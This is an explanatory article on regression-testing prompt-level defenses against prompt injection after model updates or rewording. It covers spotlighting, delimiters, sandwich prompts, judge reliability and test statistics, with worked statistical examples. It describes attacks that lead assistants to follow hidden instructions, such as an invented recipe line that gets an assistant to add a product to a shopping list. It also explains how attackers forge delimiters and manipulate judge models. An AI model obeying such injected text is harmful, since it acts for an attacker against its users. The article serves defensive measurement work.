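# Measuring whether prompt-level defenses against injection survive model updates and rewording

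## Prompt injection, defenses written into prompts, and regression testing

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software flaws, ranks prompt injection as the top security risk for such software (Geng, Yin et al., *PIArena*, 2026).

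Many developers respond by adding text to the prompt, such as a warning, a pair of markers around untrusted content, or a repeated instruction. A prompt-level defense is protection that consists only of such text, so its strength depends on how a particular model responds to a particular wording. When the provider replaces the model or a colleague tidies the wording, the defense can weaken without any error message while the application still works normally for its users. Software engineers have long used regression testing to catch such losses, but it needs some changes to work for prompts.

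### How an application assembles a prompt

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a continuation. An application usually has several inputs, so a program joins them into one sequence. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, come first, followed by the user's message and then whatever the application has fetched, such as a web page or an email. Special markers between the parts record the role of each.

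Geng and colleagues write the simplest case as R = g(I ⊕ C), where I is the instruction, C the retrieved content, ⊕ string concatenation, g the model and R its response. If an attacker edits part of C to produce C′, the model computes g(I ⊕ C′) in the same way, since nothing in the formula treats C differently from I.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, as an invented example shows. A cooking website has an assistant that summarizes recipes from other sites and can add ingredients to the user's shopping list. Its system prompt restricts it to cooking. In a direct injection, the user types the attack, such as a message telling the assistant to drop its rules and write a poem about tractors. In an indirect injection, the attack is in content the model reads. For example, a jam maker hides a line in a scone recipe, in white text on a white page, asking any AI assistant to add the maker's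 jam to the shopping list. The user asks only for a summary and never sees the line, but the assistant adds the jam to the list.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that the same sentence can be an ordinary request when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a document. They also describe "accidental" injections, in which a model acts on text that its writer meant for human readers. Deleting every command from a document would not help, because some legitimate documents, such as recipes, consist almost entirely of commands.

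The model therefore has to infer whose words it is processing. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces successful attacks to errors in that inference, in which the model treats a web page as if a user or developer had written it. The degree of confusion predicted which attacks succeeded, including standard attacks on agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. A model that correctly identified the page as retrieved data would ignore commands in it however the attacker phrased them. A test made up of familiar attack phrases could not distinguish that model from one that resists little besides those phrases.

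SQL injection is a similar flaw, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* against expecting the same fix for prompt injection, because current methods only overlay the distinction between commands and data on a technology that lacks it. In June 2026, Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that models still have no reliable way to enforce boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content.

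### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. An ASR is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed. For example, if an attack works on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To tell whether a defense helps, a tester also needs the defense effect, which is the ASR without the defense minus the ASR with it, on the same model and attacks.

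*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the common test bed for agents. It simulates four settings (office work, team chat, travel and banking) and combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to produce 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, so the injected text has no AI judge to hijack.

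### Defenses that consist of text

The simplest prompt-level defense is a warning in the system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in the document and keep to its task. Hines and colleagues tested this defense on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing one attack that told the model to abandon its task and return a single keyword. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of documents whose attack succeeded. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the ASR was between 50 and 60% without the warning, and adding the warning barely changed it. The same kind of warning noticeably lowered the ASR on the older text-davinci-003, but it remained high.

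With delimiters, the program puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text, and the system prompt tells the model to obey nothing between the symbols. This roughly halved the ASR on GPT-3.5-Turbo. But an attacker who knows the symbol can write it into the document, so that the attack appears to be outside the delimiters. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, argued early on that attackers defeat delimiters very easily. To keep attackers from guessing the symbol, Salesforce's developer guidance, *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching*, recommends a long random string, new for every call to the model. This prevents attackers from forging the delimiters, but a model that correctly recognizes them can still follow the text inside.

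Datamarking replaces each space in the document with a rare character, and the system prompt explains what the character means. In the summarization task, this reduced the ASR to about 3% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 40% to zero on text-davinci-003. In question answering, the ASR with datamarking was 8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% on GPT-4. Encoding rewrites the entire document in a scheme such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits that a capable model can decode. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, encoding reduced the ASR to zero in summarization and 1.8% in question answering. But GPT-3.5-Turbo decoded the text so badly that its ordinary work suffered, while GPT-4 handled it well. Hines and colleagues, who group delimiters, datamarking and encoding under the name spotlighting, therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

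These results cover one simple kind of attack on models that are now old, and the reason for them is uncertain. Spotlighting is meant to work by giving the model a continuous signal of where text comes from. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. The Google team varied the parts of this defense and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger phrases. They expected it to do poorly against attacks in certain languages. If the token explanation holds more widely, a new model that divides text into tokens differently could change the defense's effect even if the prompt stayed identical.

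In the sandwich defense, as Schulhoff describes it in *Sandwich Defense*, the developer places the untrusted input between two prompts so that the model reads the real task last. Debenedetti and colleagues found that position also matters for attacks, with injections near the end of a tool's output working best. In their version of the sandwich, the program repeated the user's request after every tool call. They judged this a reasonable defense against their stored attack but unlikely to withstand adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defended system. Many of the defenses they tried also raised the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, presumably by putting more emphasis on the original request.

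Developers can also label the parts of a prompt by rank, with the system prompt highest and user input lower. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

### Defenses in the model and in the code

Some defenses are built into the model. *StruQ*, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, separates prompt and data into two channels. A front end puts both into a special format, and the model is trained to follow that format. A developer who adopts such a model does not have to word the defense, but cannot carry it over to a new model, because the new model has its own training.

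Checks in ordinary code do not depend on the model following instructions. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a system prompt and used an adaptive attacker to try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. Every prompt-level defense eventually leaked secrets: the warnings at round 49, the delimiters at round 84, the ranked labels at round 247 and the sandwich at round 277. A filter in the application's code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

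That zero somewhat overstates the filter's effectiveness. The scoring rule searched replies for the secrets as exact strings, which is nearly the same test that the filter applies, so both would have missed a secret leaked in disguised form. The filter also protects only text that the developer can list in advance. It would not have kept the jam off the shopping list, but a confirmation button would have.

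Another approach restricts the agent's tools. Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, and then let the agent use only those. For example, an agent limited to reading email cannot send any. The restriction fails when the user's task and the attacker's goal need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the test cases.

### Regression testing

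Regression testing means re-running a stored set of test cases, called the regression suite, after every change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. In ordinary software, a test case is an input with a known correct output. The cooking site might have a function that converts ounces to whole grams, and a test case with 8 ounces as the input and 227 grams as the correct output. A programmer who rewrites the function runs the case again, and any other result means there is a bug. Teams often add a case for each bug they fix so that they will notice if it returns.

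A regression test suite for a prompt-level defense stores attacks instead and runs them through the application. Two features of language models make this testing harder.

Outputs vary between runs. A model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, and many providers offer a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is. Some variation can remain even at temperature zero, and the setting is no longer always available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the parameters removed in the October 2026 version of the company's programming interface. The same attack may therefore fail on one run and succeed on another with nothing changed. Testers need to repeat each test under the same conditions to measure this variation, then use a statistical comparison to decide whether a difference exceeds it.

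The other complication is that the model belongs to someone else. A careful developer asks for a snapshot, a fixed and dated version, because the provider can point other names to a different model. Google switches its "latest" names to the new model at every release, with two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that the company updated the model behind the name chat-latest on November 24, 2026, and that it will keep doing so regularly. Even a snapshot's behavior can change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights for each model ID stay constant, but that changes to the surrounding infrastructure, including safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally produce minor differences in behavior.

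Snapshots also expire. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Its GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and gave 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 30 to November 30, 2026. Both companies advise customers to test the replacement before they switch.

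### An early case study

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, were early to describe the problem as one of regression testing. Their case study had models label comments as toxic or non-toxic, and it included no attacks. They took five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023 and treated each of the ten possible pairs as an update from the older model to the newer. They tried four prompts on two datasets, one of 1,000 comments from a general platform and one of 174 GitHub discussions. The prompts were a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed instruction, and the short instruction with two worked examples.

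Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 comparisons, usually by more than five percentage points. The ten pairs of releases overlap, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. But the paper's accuracy table shows a similar pattern across the four pairs of consecutive releases, where accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons.

The same update often helped one prompt and hurt another. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy on the general comments fell from 0.767 to 0.671 with the short instruction but rose from 0.733 to 0.774 with the worked examples. A developer using the undated model name would have received that change automatically. The detailed instruction was the best of the four prompts on those comments for every model except the newest, where it scored 8.7 points below the worked examples.

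Average accuracy hid some of the regressions, meaning predictions that went from right to wrong. Across all updates, 10.9% of individual predictions regressed, and even updates that improved overall accuracy almost always caused at least one regression. In the GitHub data, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data. Ma and colleagues also ran each input 20 times to estimate how sure the models were. They found that 63.8% of the regressions were on inputs where the answers had not varied, so the problem was not limited to borderline cases.

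They concluded that a test suite should score groups of similar cases, called slices, and report a failure only when a slice's score drops past a threshold. Single answers change too often for each change to count as a bug, and an overall score can hide which cases got worse. They also asked developers to record the prompt version along with the model version. Both proposals suit injection suites, where attacks hidden in web pages and attacks hidden in emails could form separate slices. The percentages do not carry over to injection, because a model can get worse at labeling comments while getting better at ignoring planted instructions.

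### Three changes to test separately

The effect of a defense's wording depends on the model, and the attacker's wording varies too. To measure the effect of any one of these three factors, a test suite must hold the other two constant.

To test a new model, the team keeps the prompt and the stored attacks unchanged. To test a reworded defense, it keeps the model snapshot and the attacks and changes only the warning, the delimiter or the repeated instruction. To test a reworded attack, it keeps the whole application fixed and varies how the attacker asks for the same thing, which shows whether the defense blocks the attacker's goal or only one wording of it. The team chooses when to edit its prompt and has partial control over when the model changes, but attackers can reword their attacks at any time.

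Model updates and wording changes often happen together. Suppose the cooking site moves to a new model and shortens its warning in the same release, and the ASR rises from 5% to 15% over 200 attacks with one attempt each. The new model, the shorter warning, or the combination could have caused the rise. Running the suite on all four pairings of old and new model with old and new warning would separate these explanations. The team has to do this before the old snapshot's retirement date, after which requests to the old model fail.

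## From single test runs to a verdict on a change

Suppose the invented cooking site stores the jam attack as a test case. The case contains the recipe with its hidden line, the user's request for a summary, and a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. A test program builds the prompt as the live application would, sends it to one model snapshot, and lets the assistant act on a dummy shopping list. The program saves the reply and every tool call, then applies the rule to that record to mark the attack as a success or a failure. The ASR for this version of the application is the share of all stored attacks that succeed. The team then repeats the process for the changed version and checks whether the two rates differ by more than chance.

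The conclusion can be wrong because there were too few runs or because the rule for scoring them gave incorrect results. More runs reduce chance variation, but the same scoring errors will recur in them.

### Checks written in code

Testers call the rule an oracle. For the jam attack, a few lines of code can look for jam on the dummy list after the run. This check takes almost no compute, it gives the same answer every time, and injected text can't manipulate it. It can be wrong when the condition in the code doesn't match the harm the team cares about. For example, if the assistant adds the same maker's marmalade instead, a search for "jam" records the attack as failed.

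*AgentArmor* (2025) criticizes AgentDojo's checks for requiring the exact change that the attacker wanted. An agent that follows the attacker's instructions but misspells the recipient's address therefore counts as having resisted. This matters in a regression suite because the defense did fail, and the next model may spell the address correctly.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) builds its oracles from true-or-false checks on the agent's tool calls, their arguments and the emails it sent. It scores the attack separately from the user's task, since an agent can carry out both. A check that crashes counts as false, so a bug in the test code can look like a successful defense. Teams that copy this design should count crashed checks separately.

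String matching is the usual check for a planted secret or a set phrase in a reply, but it produces both misses and false alarms. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes replies that a benchmark's pattern rejected although the model had all but complied. One contained the required phrase with a typo, and another gave it in hexadecimal. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports false alarms in which an ordinary word from the attack, such as "positive", appeared in an innocent explanation. Matching whole words and requiring a minimum overlap eliminated these false alarms.

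Formatting can also defeat a string match. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) first searched AgentDojo's tool outputs for the injected text to find which ones contained an injection. AgentDojo had rewrapped the lines and escaped some characters, so the search missed every output that carried one of the standard attacks. The paper solved the problem by running the same tool call with and without the injection and comparing the two outputs.

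Running the suite without the attacks measures the oracle's false-positive rate. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes this control, and its oracle recorded a "success" in 3% of runs in one paper-review setting and 2% in one email-summary setting. An ASR of 2% in such a setting is therefore not evidence that any attack worked.

### Models as judges

Some outcomes are hard to check with code. If the hidden line is an instruction to praise the jam maker in the summary, someone has to decide what counts as praise. Testers often have another language model judge this by answering a yes-or-no question about the run.

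Testers must also choose what the judge model reads. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, the judge gets only the relevant field, such as the body of one email. In *LivePI* (2026), it gets the full record of the run and evidence from code checks, with instructions not to count an attack just because the injected text appears somewhere. The full record helps the judge work out why the agent acted, but it also exposes a second model to the attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that model judges can still be manipulated through the text they evaluate. Showing the judge a single field lowers that risk but doesn't remove it, because the attacker may have dictated the field's contents.

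Judges have been fairly accurate at scoring injection attacks when the attacker's goal was specific. In *PISmith* (2026), a judge agreed with two human annotators on 196 of 200 cases, and in all four disagreements it had accepted a partial or ambiguous result as a success. *PISmith* treats this as a false-positive rate of at most 2%, but the actual rate is higher, because the denominator should include only failed attacks and the 200 cases included successful ones. *VPI-Bench* (2025), which shows attacks to agents that operate a computer through its screen, found its judges 91 to 98% accurate on 100 hand-labeled logs.

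Judges' mistakes follow patterns. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach* found that judges often mistook a legitimate one-word answer for the result of an attack. The detector in *Just Ask Jev* raised false alarms when an agent only told the user about the injected request and asked whether to proceed. Checking with the user is good behavior in most applications, and a test suite that counts it as a successful attack penalizes a cautious model.

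Asking the judge several times does little about such mistakes. *Beyond Instruction Override* takes the majority of three answers at temperature zero. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated votes on which of two answers is better. For one family of models, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset, and going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

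Much of the evidence on judges and attacks comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce content it would normally refuse to provide. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found accuracy close to 50%. The figure is low partly because the sample contained only outputs that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, half of them false alarms, so the easy cases were missing. The variation in accuracy is more informative than the overall figure. On plain harmful requests, one judge was 45% accurate for outputs from a small Llama model and 58% for outputs from a larger Gemma model. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

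*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges tended to call safe responses unsafe, and it left one of its twelve attacks out of the numerical results because of a limitation in the evaluator. *ADVERSA* (2026) raises the possibility that a judge with safety training makes the opposite error, scoring conservatively and undercounting successful attacks.

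### What judge errors do to the ASR

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two ASRs may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives an expected ASR of 46%. On the second, it recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives an expected ASR of 60%.

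False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, as they should against a good defense. Suppose the true attack success rate is 2%, and the judge recognizes every success but also flags 2% of failures. The expected measured rate is then about 4%, and about half the reported successes are false. If a new model's style of reply raised the judge's false positive rate to 6%, the expected measured rate would rise to about 8%, even though the defense was as strong as before.

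A team that knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). It has to estimate the error rates separately for each version from hand-labeled runs. When there are few reported successes, it is often simpler for a person to read all of them and check a random sample of the reported failures for missed attacks.

### Keeping the judge fixed

The judge should keep the same snapshot, prompt and settings when the tested model changes. Otherwise, a change in ASR could come from either the application or the judge.

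Judges can change a lot between neighboring versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same research proposals. One Qwen update made the judge more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. After an update to Mistral-Small, 93% of the scores fell on a single value, although the new version still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal. These were quality scores, not verdicts on attacks, so the sizes of the shifts do not carry over to injection tests. But if an injection suite's judge started giving nearly every run the same verdict, the reported ASR could stay unchanged even if the defense got better or worse.

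The model snapshot used as a judge will also expire, so a team will eventually have to replace it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a fixed set of human-labeled examples that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The application never processes these examples, so only a change in the judge can alter their scores. In simulated evaluation streams with 200 such examples, this method detected a real switch from one Gemini judge to another in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. For a regression suite, the team can also save the full record of every run and have the new judge rescore both the old and new versions of the application.

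### How uncertain a single ASR is

Suppose the cooking site runs each of its 200 stored attacks once on each model. Four succeed on the old model (an ASR of 2%) and 12 on the new one (6%). Another sample of attacks would have given somewhat different rates, and a confidence interval shows how different they might plausibly be.

The Wilson interval works better for rates near zero than the textbook "plus or minus" formula, whose lower limit can fall below zero. For an observed rate p in n independent trials, its limits are

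[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The old model's interval runs from 0.8 to 5.0%, and the new model's from 3.5 to 10.2%. The two overlap, but that does not settle whether the rates differ, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a significant difference.

When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the true ASR is simpler to calculate. If the true ASR is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. A run of 200 attacks with no successes is therefore compatible with a true ASR of up to about 1.5%. For 20 attacks, the upper bound is about 14%, slightly below the 15% that 3/n gives.

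The code filter that Deep and colleagues tested had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.02% on its leak rate. But the rule assumes independent attempts, and their attacker was adaptive. Even if the bound held, it would cover only leaks that the exact-string oracle could detect.

### Comparing two versions

Both ASRs must count the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a jailbreak study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. For each harmful request, the new method sampled 392 responses and succeeded if the one it selected was judged harmful, while the older method got one response. The extra tries alone would raise the new method's rate. A team that allows no retries when testing one release and three when testing the next would produce a false regression for the same reason.

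Fisher's exact test suits two separate samples of attacks. Here, 16 of 400 runs succeeded, and the test gives the probability that a random split into two groups of 200 would put 12 or more of those successes in the new model's group. That probability is about 3.5%, so by the usual 5% standard, and counting only rises as evidence, the ASR went up.

A regression suite normally runs the same attacks on both versions, which allows a better comparison. McNemar's test uses only the attacks whose result changed. Suppose the 200 attacks came out like this:

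| | Fails on new model | Succeeds on new model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on old model** | 187 | 9 |
| **Succeeds on old model** | 1 | 3 |

Ten attacks had a different outcome after the update, nine of them for the worse. If the update had made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the probability of nine or more heads in ten coin tosses is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. This is stronger evidence than Fisher's test gave, because some attacks are better than others and pairing removes that source of variation. The advantage depends on how many attacks succeeded against both models. If none of the four old successes had worked on the new model, 12 changes would have been for the worse and 4 for the better, and the probability of a split at least that uneven in that direction is 3.8%.

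Missing results can leave pairs incomplete. Yang and colleagues compared judges only on examples where both had given a readable answer. When runs time out or return an error, an injection suite likewise needs to compare only attacks with results on both sides, and to count the attacks this excludes.

### How many attacks a suite needs

A test with too few attacks will often miss a real loss. The required number depends on the old rate p₁, the new rate p₂ that the team wants to be able to detect, and two error rates. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the rise, the normal approximation gives

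n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

attacks per version. For a rise from 2 to 6%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0564 = 0.076 and the squared difference is 0.0016, so n is about 407. The approximation is rough here, because 407 attacks at 2% produce only about eight successes. A standard correction for small counts raises the number to roughly 460.

The invented suite of 200 attacks would detect such a rise only about two times in three. Smaller rises require many more attacks. For a rise from 2 to 4%, the formula gives 1,242 per version. Large rises are much easier to detect, and 150 attacks per version are enough for a rise from 5 to 15%.

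Pairing reduces these sample sizes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons that allows for several answers per question. If attack outcomes differed between versions as often as in the table above, about 260 attacks, each run on both versions, would be enough to detect the rise from 2% to 6%.

### Repeated runs of the same attack

Running 40 attacks ten times each does not produce 400 independent trials, because some attacks work on nearly every run and others never do. The tenth run of an attack therefore adds little to the first nine. Measuring how well the defense works against attacks in general requires new attacks, since repeats only show how reliably each attack works.

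A common way to express the loss is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per attack and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same attack. With ten runs per attack and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 400 runs are equivalent to about 73 independent ones. If every attack either always worked or never did, they would be equivalent to 40. Zero successes would then give an upper bound near 3/40, or 7.5%, rather than 3/400, or 0.75%.

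The simplest correction is to reduce each attack to one number, its success rate on the new version minus its success rate on the old one. The standard error of the average difference is then √(Var(d)/n), where d is that difference and n is the number of attacks, not runs. This is the paired standard error in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which also gives a version for related questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead estimates the error by repeatedly drawing whole groups of runs at random. Either method can treat ten rewordings of one attack as a group, since they also tend to succeed or fail together.

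### Testing many cases at once

Splitting a suite into slices, as Ma and colleagues advise, also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if nothing has changed.

Holm's method controls this. The team sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. Suppose four slices have p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. The first is below its limit of 0.0125, but the second exceeds its limit of 0.0167, so only one slice counts as a regression. Without the correction, three would. In the judge comparison by Yang and colleagues, only two of 18 tests remained significant after this correction, both for the same upgrade on different datasets.

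The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *evalci* also offers, is less strict than Holm's method. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices that a team reports. It makes sense when someone will investigate every alarm anyway, but Holm's method is safer if an alarm automatically blocks a release.

### Stopping early

Checking results as they arrive can also cause false alarms. Li simulated monitoring software that tests for a change at the 5% level after every new observation, which is a common practice. It raised an alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. Repeated testing can also hide a real change. If a team reruns a failed suite until it passes, a weakened defense will eventually get through.

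Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows the results to be checked after every trial because it fixes the stopping limits in advance. Suppose the cooking site's test must distinguish an ASR of 2% from one of 6%. The program keeps a running total, adding ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10 for each successful attack and subtracting 0.042 for each failed one. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, it reports a regression when the total reaches 2.89 and no regression when the total falls to −2.25. Three successes in the first 12 attacks would end the test with an alarm, and 55 failures from the start without a success would end it with a pass.

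On average, this test needs about 106 trials if the ASR is 2% and 89 if it is 6%, compared with 179 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. All three numbers are lower than 407 because these tests compare one version with a fixed limit instead of comparing two measured rates. The attacks must run in random order, since a suite that begins with its oldest and weakest attacks would pass too soon.

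### AgentAssay's three verdicts

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines many of these methods in a framework for regression testing of agents, and also covers deliberate faults and coverage measures. It is a single-author technical report from March 2026 with accompanying software.

Its main idea is to add a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. The team sets a minimum pass rate. The agent passes if the whole Wilson interval is at or above that minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. The lower limit of the interval is about 79% after 50 trials and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 trials it is 85.1%, and the agent passes. For a defense, the pass rate is the share of attacks that fail. With a ceiling of 5% on the ASR, the old model's 4 successful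 attacks in 200 would be narrowly inconclusive, since the upper limit is 5.03%.

The third verdict, "inconclusive", is useful because a small test suite often cannot distinguish a sound defense from a weakened one, and a pass/fail rule hides this. When a security check is inconclusive, the cautious choice is to hold the release and run more attacks.

In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj compares two versions with Fisher's test or a normal approximation. A fail verdict also requires the observed drop in the pass rate to be at least a set margin, δ, which keeps trivial differences from blocking a release. The paper claims a 90% chance of a fail verdict when the true drop is exactly δ, but the chance is at most about 50%, because the observed drop falls short of the margin about half the time. With 407 attacks per version, a true rise in ASR from 2% to 6% and a four-point margin, the verdict would be "fail"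 in about 50% of cases, "inconclusive" in 40% and "pass" in 10%. A two-point margin would raise the chance of a fail verdict to the claimed 90%.

AgentAssay also gets some of its worked numbers wrong. In an example about detecting a drop in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, it gives 109 trials for a fixed-size test and an average of 34 for a sequential test when the agent has regressed. Its own formulas give about 189 and 54. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 189 trials are for comparing two measured rates, while the sequential test uses a fixed limit. A fixed-size test against the same limit needs about 102 trials, so sequential testing saves roughly half the trials, not the 69% in the example.

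### What AgentAssay's evaluation measured

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The main result is that sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78%, from 100 to 22. However, every agent passed every trial in this comparison, so the running total moved by the same amount each time and the test always stopped at trial 22. That is the minimum number of trials needed for a pass, so we can learn little from it about agents that sometimes fail.

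For the same reason, the experiment did not test whether the method finds regressions. Bhardwaj reports 0% detection for pass/fail testing and 86% for "behavioral fingerprints", which summarize features such as tool use and the length of a run. But there was no drop in the pass rate to detect, and Bhardwaj left experiments with deliberate regressions for a later version. Because the experiment had no known change to find, the 86% may include false alarms. That figure comes from the results table, and the text gives 79% for the same method.

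The cost figures need similar care. The $227 total is about three cents per trial, but the most expensive model in the cost table averaged a third of a cent. The advertised 100% saving comes from analyzing stored runs instead of making new ones, but a new model has no stored runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version for regressions requires fresh runs.

A team should measure its own cost per run because prices vary widely. Comparing two versions with 407 attacks each takes 814 runs, which would cost less than $3 at a third of a cent per run. Bhardwaj says complex agent runs cost $5 to $15 each, and at $5 the same comparison would cost about $4,000. Bhardwaj's evaluation included no adversarial tests, so it provides no evidence on how often attacks succeed or how much their success varies between runs.

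## What a model update does to a defense

A regression suite usually runs attacks against the complete application, so it reports one ASR per version, with the defense in place. That rate depends on the defense effect and on the model's own resistance to injected instructions, which the ASR without the defense measures. A model update can change both, and the changes can cancel out.

### The four-cell design

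To separate the two, a team runs the same attacks on the old and new models, each with the defense off and on. Turning the defense off means deleting only the defense text. For delimiters, that text includes both the markers and the sentence explaining them.

Suppose the invented cooking site runs 200 attacks, with one attempt each, in all four cells:

| | ASR, defense off | ASR, defense on | Defense effect |
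|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| **New model** | 12% | 11% | 1 point |

With the defense on, the number of successful attacks rose from 20 to 22, which is well within chance variation, so the suite reports no regression. Yet the warning used to lower the ASR by 30 points and now lowers it by 1. If A is the ASR with the defense off, D the ASR with it on, and E = A − D the defense effect, then

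D(new) − D(old) = [A(new) − A(old)] − [E(new) − E(old)] = −28 − (−29) = +1 point.

The new model's better resistance hid the warning's loss of effect. The site is about as safe as before against these attacks, but it now depends almost entirely on the model. If the next model has the old one's resistance and the warning still lowers the ASR by one point, the ASR will jump to 39%. The suite will show a large regression, and the team will probably blame the latest update, although the warning had lost its effect one update earlier.

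A defense's effect can shrink even when the defense is no weaker, because the effect can never exceed the ASR with the defense off. On the new model, even a perfect warning could lower the ASR by only 12 points. It therefore helps to calculate the share of otherwise successful attacks that the defense stops, E/A. Here that share fell from 75% to about 8%. If the ASR with the defense on had dropped to 3%, the effect would have shrunk from 30 points to 9, but the warning would still have stopped 75% of otherwise successful attacks.

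Even the share can mislead, because the attacks that succeed on the new model are not the same ones that succeeded on the old model. In the example, 24 attacks succeed on the new model with the defense off, and the warning stops two of them. The team should check how many of those same 24 the warning stopped on the old model. If it stopped only four, it was never much use against them, and the new model now resists the attacks that the warning used to stop, even without the warning. If it stopped 18, the new model no longer follows a warning that the old one followed. The totals in the table fit both explanations, so the team has to save the result of each attack to tell which is right.

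### A published example

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report from July 2026, gives figures for all four cells. The defense consists of probes rather than text in a prompt. The probes inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The attacker, an automated tool called Shade from the security firm Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

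With the model's thinking mode on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without probes and 2.09% with them. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.56% and 0.18%. The probes cut the success rate by a similar proportion on both models, about 70% on Opus 4.8 and 68% on Opus 5. The reduction in percentage points fell from 4.94 to 0.38 because far fewer attempts succeeded against Opus 5 even without probes.

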